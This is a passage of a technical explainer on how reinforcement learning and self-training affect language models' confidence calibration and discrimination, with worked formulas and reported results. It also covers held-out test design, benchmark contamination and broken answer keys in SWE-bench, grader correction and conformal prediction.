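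The usual reward also doesn't depend on how confident the model says it is. A model that calls a wrong answer "99% certain" gets the same reward as one that calls it a guess. Meanwhile, training makes rewarded responses more probable, and nothing in the reward stops the probability of a single response from approaching 100%. A model that puts all the probability on one right response earns the maximum reward, but so does one that spreads it over several. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) claim in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that the best solution must put all the probability on one right response, but their proof shows only that this is one of the best solutions.

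Qwen3-8B was trained on mathematics problems with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method that rewards each response relative to the average for its question. During training, its average confidence on one competition rose from 0.88 to above 0.98.

Whether this made the model more overconfident depends on the measure. Its average ECE across five mathematics tests fell, mainly because it got more answers right. Ma and colleagues also report the calibration error for only those bands where confidence exceeds accuracy. This error rose from 0.312 to 0.362 when they measured confidence by the probability of the whole response, but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 when the model stated its confidence.

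Discrimination worsened more consistently. The AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.749 for response probability and from 0.609 to 0.532 for stated confidence. After training, the model's stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline in two models specialised in mathematics. As GRPO raised their accuracy, a right response became less likely to have higher confidence than a wrong response to the same question.

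### Why a squared penalty rewards honesty

If the model has to state its confidence, the reward can depend on that number too. RLCR, a method published by Damani and colleagues in 2025, subtracts a squared error from the reward for correctness. Write *c* for the stated confidence, and count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

reward = correctness − (*c* − correctness)²

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *c*)², and a wrong one earns −*c*². If the answer has probability *p* of being right,

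average reward = *p* − *p*(1 − *c*)² − (1 − *p*)*c*² = *p*² − (*c* − *p*)²

The last term is zero when *c* = *p* and negative otherwise, so the model scores highest on average when it states its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, the model scores an average of 0.36 by stating 60%, 0.32 by stating 80% and 0.20 by stating 100%.

The best possible reward, *p*², also rises with accuracy, so training still favors correct answers. With the squared penalty alone, a model could earn a perfect score by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

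A scoring rule is strictly proper if a model gets the best average score only by stating its actual chance of being right. The absolute difference between the stated confidence *c* and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) is not strictly proper. If the reward is the result minus this difference, a model with probability *p* of being right gets an average reward of (2*p* − 1)*c*. When *p* is 60%, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.12 and stating 100% gives 0.20, so the model does best by claiming certainty.

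Ma and colleagues compared RLCR with GRPO and with their own method, DCPO, on the same model and training problems. The table gives averages over the five mathematics tests.

| Training | Measure of confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | Response probability | 49.0% | 0.311 |
| No further training | Stated | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | Response probability | 60.4% | 0.248 |
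| GRPO | Stated | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | Stated | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | Stated | 60.8% | 0.128 |

RLCR reduced the calibration error far more than GRPO did, but Ma and colleagues argue that it sacrifices accuracy. RLCR was 3.9 points less accurate than GRPO when the GRPO model didn't have to output its confidence, but only 0.9 points less accurate when it did. In the second comparison, RLCR was more accurate than GRPO on three of the five tests.

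Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, found a larger loss of accuracy. In four comparisons, covering two models on science questions and tasks that require software tools, RLCR was 4 to 9 points less accurate than GRPO. Both groups were proposing alternatives to RLCR, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

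RLCR adds correctness and calibration together into one reward for the whole response. If a model reasons well but states too much confidence, the calibration penalty also makes the reasoning less probable. DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization) rewards them separately. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The correctness reward affects only the tokens before the marker, and the calibration reward affects only the confidence tokens.

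Ma and colleagues justify the split with a theorem. They assume that a model is overconfident and that its right responses tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. Under these assumptions, raising accuracy shifts probability towards high-confidence responses and so raises average confidence, but improving calibration requires lowering it.

But the theorem's conclusion about the direction of calibration's effect assumes that accuracy is fixed, so it doesn't show that more accurate models must become more overconfident. Suppose training moves 10% of the probability from wrong responses with 80% confidence to right responses with 90% confidence. Average confidence rises by 1 percentage point and accuracy by 10, so the gap between them narrows.

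The experiments give better support for separating the rewards. When Ma and colleagues combined the rewards but left the rest of DCPO unchanged, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and the ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258. On three programming tests, DCPO matched GRPO's average accuracy (51.5% versus 51.4%) and had a lower average ECE (0.175 versus 0.287).

DCPO also changes the target for the stated confidence. GRPO already samples several responses to each question (eight in these experiments), and the share that are right estimates the model's chance of success. DCPO mixes this share with the result for the individual response, which counts as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If five of eight responses are right, the share is 62.5%, and with equal weights the target would be 81% for a right response and 31% for a wrong one.

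The reward is the negative of the absolute difference between the model's stated confidence and this target, which can encourage overconfidence for the reason given above. If the model can't tell which five responses are right, its reward is highest when it states 81% every time, although only 62.5% are right. If it can tell, it learns from the individual results to state more confidence in its right responses. This second effect seems to have mattered more in practice. The ECE was 0.209 with the group's share as the only target, 0.138 with individual results only and 0.128 with both. However, using individual results only lowered accuracy from 60.8% to 58.7%.

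### Training the ranking directly

Wang and colleagues' CAPO (calibration-aware policy optimization) targets discrimination, the ability to rank correct responses above incorrect ones. It measures confidence by the average log-probability of the tokens in a response and doesn't have the model state its confidence. That average isn't an estimate of the chance that the response is right, so CAPO can improve the ranking without producing a calibrated percentage.

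For each pair of one right and one wrong response to the same question, define

lead = average log-probability of the right response − average log-probability of the wrong response

Wang and colleagues show that a simplified form of GRPO pushes up the right response's lead over the wrong one with the same force for every pair. The ranking depends only on whether the lead is positive. Training can therefore widen leads that are already positive while some wrong responses still rank above right ones.

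CAPO replaces this constant push with one that shrinks as the lead grows:

push ∝ 1 ÷ (1 + exp(lead/τ))

where τ is a number the developer sets, 0.5 for the larger of their two models. If the wrong response is ahead by 0.2, the push is 0.60. If the right response is ahead by 1, it is 0.12. Training thus concentrates on pairs in the wrong order.

On a 2025 mathematics competition, the probability of ranking a right response above a wrong one was 0.78 with CAPO and 0.63 with GRPO for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it was 0.79 with CAPO and 0.54 with GRPO. These probabilities compare responses to the same question, so they aren't equivalent to the AUROCs given elsewhere, which compare answers to different questions. CAPO's accuracy was comparable to GRPO's or better.

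Better ranking also helped in choosing among several answers. With a selection method that uses confidence, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 38.3% of the problems from two 30-problem competitions after CAPO and 33.3% after GRPO, a difference of three problems. When Wang and colleagues let the models decline to answer if their confidence was low, CAPO gave a better trade-off between the share of questions answered and the accuracy of those answers.

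CAPO's filter could leave some overconfidence in place. It excludes right responses to which the original model assigned very low probability, because they may be lucky guesses, and wrong responses to which the model assigned very high probability, because they may contain good reasoning with a small slip. But some of these wrong responses will be the confident mistakes that a user most needs the model to recognise. Wang and colleagues found that training became unstable without the filter, so removing it isn't a simple solution.

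### Learning from rejected solutions

Developers can also use ordinary fine-tuning to teach a model to judge its answers. In STaR, an established method of self-training, a model solves problems and then trains only on the solutions whose answers match an answer key, so it never trains on wrong solutions labelled as wrong. *EPICAR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) introduced EpiCaR (epistemically-calibrated reasoning), which adds those labels.

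In each round, the model writes several solutions to every problem. The correct ones are used to train it to solve the problem. All of them are used to train it on a second task, in which it reads a solution and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct. The probability of "yes", normalised as in Xie and colleagues' method, serves as the model's confidence. Both tasks train the same parameters, so there is no separate verifier.

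Yeom and colleagues ran three rounds on a large collection of competition-style mathematics problems. The table shows three of the six models.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | None | 7.6% | 0.376 | 0.555 |
| Llama-3-3B | STaR | 7.4% | 0.382 | 0.562 |
| Llama-3-3B | EpiCaR | 8.6% | 0.108 | 0.568 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | None | 41.4% | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | STaR | 38.2% | 0.124 | 0.430 |
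| Qwen-3-1.7B | EpiCaR | 42.3% | 0.297 | 0.637 |
| Qwen-3-8B | None | 45.9% | 0.196 | 0.727 |
| Qwen-3-8B | STaR | 49.5% | 0.179 | 0.710 |
| Qwen-3-8B | EpiCaR | 49.8% | 0.131 | 0.797 |

ECE fell most for Llama-3-3B, but that model gets more than 90% of the problems wrong, so it can become well calibrated just by reporting low confidence almost every time. Its AUROC barely changed, which means it learned little about which solutions were right.

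The result for Qwen-3-8B is more useful because its accuracy, calibration and discrimination all improved. EpiCaR raised the AUROC of all six models but increased the ECE of three of them, including Qwen-3-1.7B. Temperature scaling then lowered that model's ECE from 0.297 to 0.079.

### A teacher that has seen the answer

Self-distillation is a newer method in which one model acts as both teacher and student. The student's prompt contains only the question, while the teacher's also contains extra information, such as a correct solution or feedback from a test. The student writes a response, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. This teaches the student to reason more as it would with the extra information.

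When the response includes a statement of confidence, the teacher can reasonably put nearly all its probability on "100%", because its prompt contains the solution. Training makes the student copy that certainty, but the student won't have the solution when it answers a user's question. If it gets such questions right 60% of the time, its stated confidence should be 60%. The same mistake occurs in the prize-or-frog game, where a model copies an expert's choices without having the expert's information.

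Zhang and colleagues prove that, whenever the extra information makes success more likely, the teacher's chance of success is on average too high a target for the student's confidence. Their method, CaOPD (calibration-aware on-policy distillation), replaces the teacher's confidence with the student's success rate. The student attempts each question several times without the extra information, and a verifier marks the attempts. If five of eight are right, 62.5% replaces the stated confidence in both the student's response and the teacher's prompt. The rest of the training stays the same, so the student still learns its reasoning from the better-informed teacher.

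The table shows results for Qwen3-8B with SDFT, one of two self-distillation methods they tested.

| Task | Training | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | None | 31.0% | 89.7% | 0.587 |
| Science questions | SDFT | 49.1% | 97.2% | 0.486 |
| Science questions | SDFT with CaOPD | 50.0% | 38.2% | 0.266 |
| Tool use | None | 64.7% | 97.1% | 0.324 |
| Tool use | SDFT | 67.6% | 99.6% | 0.321 |
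| Tool use | SDFT with CaOPD | 70.6% | 69.9% | 0.228 |

Self-distillation narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' own figures, although they write that it widens the gap. Mean confidence rose in all eight of their comparisons, which covered two models, two tasks and two methods, but accuracy rose more each time. Self-distillation therefore didn't create most of the overconfidence, which was already severe. However, it pushed stated confidence so close to 100% that, on tool use, the chance of a right answer having strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.396 to 0.085. In most of the remaining pairs, the right and wrong answers must have had equal confidence. CaOPD raised the chance to 0.555.

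CaOPD left considerable calibration errors. On tool use, the model's mean confidence was within one point of its accuracy, but an ECE of 0.228 means it was overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others. On science questions, its mean confidence was 12 points below its accuracy.

CaOPD added little computation when used with SDPO, the other self-distillation method, because it could reuse attempts that training already produced. The ECE on tool use fell from 0.298 to 0.133, and accuracy rose from 66.2% to 70.9%. On science questions, the ECE fell only from 0.157 to 0.141. Zhang and colleagues found that about eight attempts per question were enough. With a single attempt, the target can only be 0% or 100%, and the model stayed overconfident.

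The correction depends on a verifier to mark the attempts. For open-ended tasks that have no verifier, Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring how well the student's attempts agree with the teacher's answer. This agreement would be an outside check only if the teacher's extra information included a trusted answer.

### Poor ranking and unfamiliar questions

Rescaling can't in general repair the ranking of a model's answers, and a more flexible correction after training may not help either. Ma and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict whether the GRPO model's answers were right from statistics on the model's token probabilities. Its predictions had an AUROC of 0.575, compared with 0.749 for the plain probability of the response. They conclude that GRPO had distorted the model's internal signals. But the plain probability came from the same model and ranked its answers fairly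 well, so the problem may be the added network.

A method that improves calibration on one kind of question can also worsen it on another. After EpiCaR training on competition-style mathematics, Qwen-3-8B answered 89.5% of a set of easier school problems correctly, up from 85.9%, but its ECE on them rose from 0.215 to 0.364. At 89.5% accuracy, overconfidence can account for at most about 0.105 of that ECE, so most of the error must be underconfidence. The model probably carried over the low confidence it had learned from problems it solved only half the time. Its AUROC still improved, from 0.654 to 0.722. For Llama-3-3B, the ECE on the same school problems fell from 0.303 to 0.020, so the effect on unfamiliar questions is hard to predict from the method alone.

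CaOPD's calibration carried over only partly to a new subject. When Zhang and colleagues used CaOPD to train Qwen3-8B on tool use and then tested it on chemistry questions, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.358, compared with 0.599 for SDFT without the correction. Further training on chemistry, with verified success rates for the new questions, lowered the ECE to 0.126.

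## Testing on held-out data from outside the loop

Zhang and colleagues found that CaOPD's calibration carried over poorly to chemistry by testing the model on chemistry questions with known answers that it had not trained on. Such a held-out set is useful only if its answers come from outside the model and nobody uses it to train the model or to make any decision about training, including when to stop. Its questions must also resemble those the model will be asked in use. Qwen3-30B was far better calibrated on school mathematics than on trivia, so a developer who tested it only on mathematics would have badly misjudged its calibration on trivia.

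Searching for identical wording isn't enough to keep the training and test sets separate. If "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" is in the training data, "*Middlemarch* is a novel by which author?" doesn't belong in the test set. Dividing the material by fact or by source document is safer than dividing it by question. A model that writes its own training questions can also write one that is in the test set by chance, so each round's generated data needs to be checked against the test set.

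### Three sets for a model retrained in rounds

Suppose a developer has 3,000 questions with trusted answers and plans five rounds of self-training. One reasonable division is as follows.

| Set | Questions | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,800 | Trusted answers or verdicts during training |
| Calibration | 600 | Fitting the temperature, choosing settings, deciding when to stop |
| Test | 600 | Measuring accuracy and confidence once those choices are final |

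The calibration set can't also serve as the test set, because a temperature or stopping point chosen to suit those 600 questions will partly fit quirks of that sample. If labels are scarce, the developer can fit on one half and test on the other, then swap the halves, as Sumit and colleagues did.

In each round, the developer trains the model, refits the temperature, and only then runs the test. If the developer undoes a round because of a bad result, they are using the test set to select the model. They can avoid this by leaving the test results unread until the last round, or by setting aside different test questions for each round, though this makes each set smaller.

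The most useful things to record are the model's answer to each question, its confidence, and whether the answer was right. The developer can later use these to calculate accuracy, mean confidence, ECE, AUROC and the accuracy of the most confident fifth of answers. The record also needs the exact prompt and the method of measuring confidence, since Kim and Kang found that the text before an answer can greatly change its token confidence. It should also include how many times anyone has looked at each held-out set.

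### How many questions a test needs

With 600 questions and 57% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.57 × 0.43/600), or 2.0 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 4 points either way. A 5-point gap between confidence and accuracy, about the size of the drift in Sumit and colleagues' standard loop, would barely exceed that margin. Halving the interval takes four times as many questions, and narrowing it to 1 point either way would take about 9,400.

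Measured accuracy is much less certain within each confidence band than across all the answers. If the 600 answers fall evenly into ten bands, each band has 60, and its accuracy is uncertain by up to 13 points. A band with 75% confidence and 65% measured accuracy could therefore be perfectly calibrated.

Very high confidence is even harder to check. If a model assigns 99% confidence to each of 100 answers and gets them all right, its true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 97%. Ruling out an accuracy below 99% takes about 300 answers without an error.

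Testing two rounds on the same questions measures the change between them more precisely than using different questions for each. Suppose retraining corrects 42 of the 600 answers and makes 30 correct ones wrong, for a net gain of 2 points. The 95% interval for that change is about plus or minus 2.8 points. With a different 600 questions in each round, it would be about plus or minus 5.6 points.

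### Why small tests inflate ECE

ECE treats every gap between confidence and accuracy as positive, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling out. For a perfectly calibrated model, the expected gap in a band with confidence *p* and *n* answers is roughly

0.8 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Suppose a model uses ten confidence levels equally often, from 5% to 95%, and its long-run accuracy at each level matches its confidence. Its true expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but a finite test will give a higher figure.

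| Test questions | Expected ECE |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 300 | 0.06 |
| 600 | 0.04 |
| 6,000 | 0.01 |

The inflation is largest for models that are nearly calibrated. If a model is really 20 points overconfident in every confidence band, chance widens some gaps and narrows others, so the average gap stays close to 20 points.

After temperature scaling, Sumit and colleagues' model had an ECE of 0.074 on 300 questions. Chance alone would give an ECE of about 0.06 under the assumptions in the table, so the model's true calibration error may be much smaller than 0.074. The exact baseline depends on their bands and on how the model's confidence was spread.

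A developer can use simulation to estimate the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get on any test. The simulation keeps the model's confidence on each question, randomly marks each answer right with probability equal to that confidence, computes the ECE, and repeats this many times. If the model's actual ECE falls within the usual range of the simulated ones, it is no evidence of miscalibration. The difference between mean confidence and accuracy doesn't have the ECE's upward bias, so it is worth reporting next to the ECE.

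### How repeated use wears out a test

Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on the same 600 questions and keeps the best one. If all 20 have a true accuracy of 57% and their chance errors are independent, the best will score about 61% on average. In practice, versions of one model share many errors, so the effect is smaller.

Statisticians can correct for 20 comparisons if the developer fixed all 20 versions beforehand. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies the harder case in which each new version depends on earlier test results. This happens when a developer uses those results to tune settings or decide when to stop.

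Their experiment shows how much a reused held-out set can overstate accuracy. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random yes-or-no label, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time. An imaginary analyst kept the features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, by at least one standard error in each. A classifier that let up to 500 of these features vote on the label scored over 63% on the held-out set.

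A short calculation reproduces that figure. About 500 of the 10,000 features pass the filter by chance. On the held-out set, each leans towards the right label by an average of 0.015 standard deviations. Together, they lean that way by 0.34 standard deviations, which is enough to give the right label 63% of the time.

Dwork and colleagues propose a remedy called Thresholdout, which puts a program between the developer and the held-out set. The developer submits a model, and the program compares the model's average scores on the training and held-out sets.

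- If the averages differ by less than a threshold plus a little random noise, the program returns the training average.
- If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
- When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

When Thresholdout returns the training average, which the developer already knows, the developer learns only that the held-out average is close to it. The noise hides the influence of any single held-out example. In the experiment, the threshold was 4 points, and the accuracy Thresholdout reported was off by about 4 points at most.

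The number of checks can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, but the number that exceed the threshold can grow only with its square. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes this as a limit of the method. The proof also requires a very large held-out set. With its constants, running 20 checks accurate to 5 points, with only one allowed to exceed the threshold, would take about 4.5 million held-out examples. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiment and say that the proof's values aren't meant for direct use.

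In self-training, if the "training average" is the model's agreement with its own pseudo-labels, it will be far above the model's accuracy on trusted answers, so almost every check will use up some of the budget. Thresholdout would therefore need trusted answers for the training set as well as the holdout set.

SparseValidate, a second method from the same paper, suits a small project better. It answers each check with only "alarm" or "no alarm" and limits the number of alarms. Suppose a developer runs up to 20 checks on 600 questions and stops after two alarms. There are 211 possible histories with zero, one or two alarms. For a model chosen without using the test, the chance that its measured accuracy is off by 10 percentage points or more is at most about 1 in 80,000. Even if every history leads to a different final model, the chance for that model is at most 211 times as high, or about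 0.3%.

### Leaked questions and faulty answer keys

A test can also fail because its questions have entered the training data or its answer key is wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports both faults in a widely used set of 500 programming tasks. Each task gives a model a bug report from an open-source project and checks its fix with hidden tests. Engineers had already screened the tasks for unfair tests in 2024.

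To look for leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the official fix and could vary its approach. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the official fix or details of the task text for some tasks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than the task's ID. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter missing from the task description, and GPT-5.2's reasoning referred to the software version that introduced it.

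To check the tests, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details of the official fix, such as a particular function name, and rejected other fixes that worked. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention.

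That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the full set. OpenAI audited tasks that models had failed, so it was likely to find tests that reject correct work but unlikely to find tests that accept incorrect work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, also labels the benchmark flawed on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

Leaked test answers and faulty answer keys distort measured overconfidence in opposite directions. A model that has memorized test answers is more accurate on the test than in use, so it will seem less overconfident than it is. If a key rejects correct work on 16% of tasks, a calibrated model that is 85% confident and right 85% of the time will score only about 71%, so it will seem 14 points overconfident.

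OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents, supervised by a researcher, then reviewed the flagged tasks, and five engineers separately reviewed each one. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers' review found 249, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is faulty.

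The best models improved from 23.3% to 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro in eight months. If 27% to 34% of the tasks are broken, at least 8 to 14 points of that final score must come from broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes, and a high score on those tasks is poor evidence that a model deserves confidence.

### Tests that the model writes or grades

The two reviews of SWE-bench Pro also give some evidence about using models to check a test. The agents named weak tests as the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks, compared with 9.4% for the engineers. The engineers were stricter in general, but the difference was largest for weak tests, and the agents missed more cases of this fault, the only one that makes a model look better than it is.

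The bias is easier to see when the model being tested also writes the answer key. If it always gives the same answer to the same question, it will score 100% on that key, whatever its true accuracy. If it wrongly treats every year divisible by four as a leap year, it can write a program that accepts 1900 as a leap year and a test that requires that result. The test will detect a coding slip but not the leap-year error, because the program and the test share it.

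Training can make a test more misleading when the answer key comes from the model's own votes. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, training on votes widened the gap between how often a model agreed with its own majority answers and how often it was correct. A developer who used those votes as an answer key would have overestimated the model's improvement.

A model other than the one being trained is a better source of test labels, but its labels can still be wrong. Khan and Misri used one model to write their test labels and another to check them. The two models rarely disagreed, but both could have made the same mistakes.

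### Correcting many model grades with a few trusted ones

Model-made grades are easy to produce, so they are worth keeping. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small trusted sample to measure the grader's average error and subtracts that error from the grades on a much larger sample.

Suppose a model grades 10,000 of its own answers and marks 90% as correct. Experts then grade another 200 answers drawn at random from the same source. The model marks 91% of these as correct, but only 78% are, so it overestimates accuracy on this sample by 13 percentage points.

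estimated accuracy = average model grade on the large sample + (average trusted grade − average model grade on the trusted sample)

= 0.90 + (0.78 − 0.91) = 0.77

The uncertainty has a part from each sample. With *N* answers in the large sample and *n* in the trusted one,

standard error = √( variance of model grades/*N* + variance of (trusted grade − model grade)/*n* )

The second part depends on how often the two grades differ. Suppose the model wrongly passes 28 of the 200 answers and wrongly fails two. The standard error is then 2.6 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 72% to 82%. If the model's average confidence is 90%, the developer can be sure the model is overconfident.

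The 200 trusted grades alone would have given an estimate of 78% with a standard error of 2.9 points. The 10,000 model grades therefore helped only about as much as 50 more trusted ones. A better grader that wrongly passed six answers and wrongly failed two would reduce the standard error to about 1.5 points, which would otherwise take about 800 trusted grades.

With a grader that passes everything, the estimate is 1 + (0.78 − 1), or 78%, the same as without the grader. A grader that guesses at random makes the estimate less precise than using the trusted sample alone. A later version of the method avoids this by giving the model's grades less weight when they correlate poorly with the trusted ones.

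The method corrects for the grader's bias only if the trusted answers are a random sample of all answers. If experts grade only easy questions, on which the grader is rarely too lenient, the estimate for the rest will be too high. Training can also change how lenient the grader is, so the developer needs trusted grades for new answers after each round. The same correction works within a single band of confidence, but the trusted sample in that band may be very small.

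### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses held-out answers to build a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It leaves the overconfident model's own probabilities unchanged.

For a multiple-choice exam, the developer first gives every calibration question a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option. A high score means that the right answer surprised the model. With *n* calibration questions and an allowed error rate α, the threshold is the score at position

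(*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

in order from smallest to largest. With 99 questions and α = 10%, that is the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.85. For a new question, the set then includes every option to which the model gives at least 15%. If the probabilities are 70%, 20%, 7% and 3%, the set contains the first two options.

The guarantee comes from counting ranks. If the 99 calibration questions and the new one come from the same source in random order, the new question's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case the set contains the right answer. Statisticians call data exchangeable when their order carries no information.

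The argument doesn't depend on how good the model is. If the model often assigns the right option a probability of only 1%, the threshold rises to 0.99 and the sets include nearly every option. An overconfident model therefore gets large sets, which are less useful but still contain the right option at the promised rate. With eight or fewer calibration questions, a 90% set has to include every option.

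The 90% is an average over questions, so the rate can be higher on easy questions and lower on hard ones. It is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration questions, the true rate for a particular calibration set is typically about 3 points above or below 90%.

Related methods apply to free text. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) took GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions and kept only the claims above a confidence threshold, aiming to limit the share of false claims among those kept. A stricter threshold doesn't always lower this share. If an answer has three true claims and one false one, removing two of the true ones raises the false share from 25% to 50%. Their method therefore starts with the strictest threshold and relaxes it only while the estimated share stays within the limit. In tests, it met the limit at every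 level they tried and kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives. The true and false labels came from checking each claim against reference answers.

A developer who retrains a model in rounds can recompute the scores and the threshold for each new model. The guarantee then holds in each round, provided that the calibration questions did not influence training and that new questions still come from the same source as they did.

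### When the model chooses its own inputs

That last condition fails if the model decides which questions come next. Suppose 90% of the calibration questions are ordinary and 10% are unusual, and the sets contain the right answer for 95% of the ordinary ones and 45% of the unusual ones. Overall, they contain the right answer for 90% of the questions. If the model picks unusual questions half the time, that drops to 70%.

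In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (2022), Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues studied this problem in protein design. A design program uses a model trained on measured proteins to propose new ones with high predicted quality. The relation between a protein and its quality stays the same, but the proposed proteins depend on the training data. The researchers call this feedback covariate shift. The model is most likely to have overestimated quality where its predictions are highest, so its past errors are a poor guide to its errors on the new proteins.

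Their solution is to weight each known protein:

weight ∝ chance that the design program proposes it ÷ chance that it appears in the training data

In the example with unusual questions, each ordinary question would get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each unusual question would get 0.5/0.1, or 5. The full method is more elaborate because the design program's choices depend on the data. For each known protein, the designer calculates what the program would have proposed if that protein had been the new one. The designer can do this because they know how the program chooses, even if they don't know how good its proposals are.

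Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein that other researchers had measured. They trained models on 96, 192 or 384 variants and aimed for intervals that contained the true brightness 90% of the time. Over 2,000 trials per setting, the highest rate was 92.4%. But with little data and a strong preference for high predictions, many intervals covered the entire range of brightness.

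A simpler weighting, which treats the design program's choices as independent of the data, has no guarantee here. In these experiments it tended to give intervals that were too wide, so ignoring the feedback doesn't always make the results overconfident.

A developer with plenty of data can keep a separate calibration set, which makes the simpler weighting valid again because those examples were not used to train the model. Fannjiang and colleagues did this with 10,000 calibration examples of a virus shell protein, and coverage stayed very close to 90%. At the strongest preference for high predictions, more than 17% of the designed proteins got an infinite interval, because they were so far from anything measured that the data could set no useful limit on the model's error.

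Several rounds of feedback make the calculation much harder. In *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) proved that a conformal guarantee is possible for practically any process that generates data. The weight of each example is the probability that it came last, given all the examples but not their order. Computing this exactly requires knowing the probability of every possible order and adding these up, and 20 examples have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. For systems that choose their own data, Prinster and colleagues derived versions that are practical to compute, and these kept their coverage in simulated protein design and active learning.

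*Conformal Policy Control* uses the same idea to decide how far a retrained model may depart from a trusted older one. The method limits how much more probable any output can be under the new model than under the old one. It starts with a strict limit and relaxes it while the weighted risk estimate, including a worst-case allowance for the next output, stays within the tolerance. Estimating the risk of several candidates and deploying the one that departs furthest from the old model while still looking safe would favour candidates whose risk happens to be underestimated.

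One of their experiments comes close to self-training with an outside check. A language model with 14 million parameters generated sequences that stand in for biological molecules, an exact function scored them, and the model trained on the scored sequences. With no limit on invalid sequences, more than 80% of those it generated were soon invalid, even though every round included outside scores. The method kept this share at the chosen level. Moderate limits also led to slightly better sequences than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

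This guarantee holds on average, which may not be enough. A procedure with no risk in nine runs out of ten and a 50% risk in the tenth has an average risk of 5%. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) aim to keep the risk below the limit with high probability in each round. They estimate how far any candidate's risk estimate could fall below its true risk, and add that margin to every candidate's estimate. Their guarantee is only approximate for finite data and assumes that the developer has a safe model to fall back on.

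If a trusted answer arrives after each prediction, the threshold can also adjust itself as it goes. In the method that *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) describes, it changes after each prediction by

+η(1 − α) if the set missed the right answer, −ηα if the set contained it

where η is the step size. With α = 10% and η = 0.1, a miss raises the threshold by 0.09 and a hit lowers it by 0.01, so the threshold holds steady when one set in ten misses. If the developer used the model's own preferred answer as the "right" one, every set that contained it would count as a hit. The threshold would keep falling until the sets contained nothing else, however often that answer was wrong.
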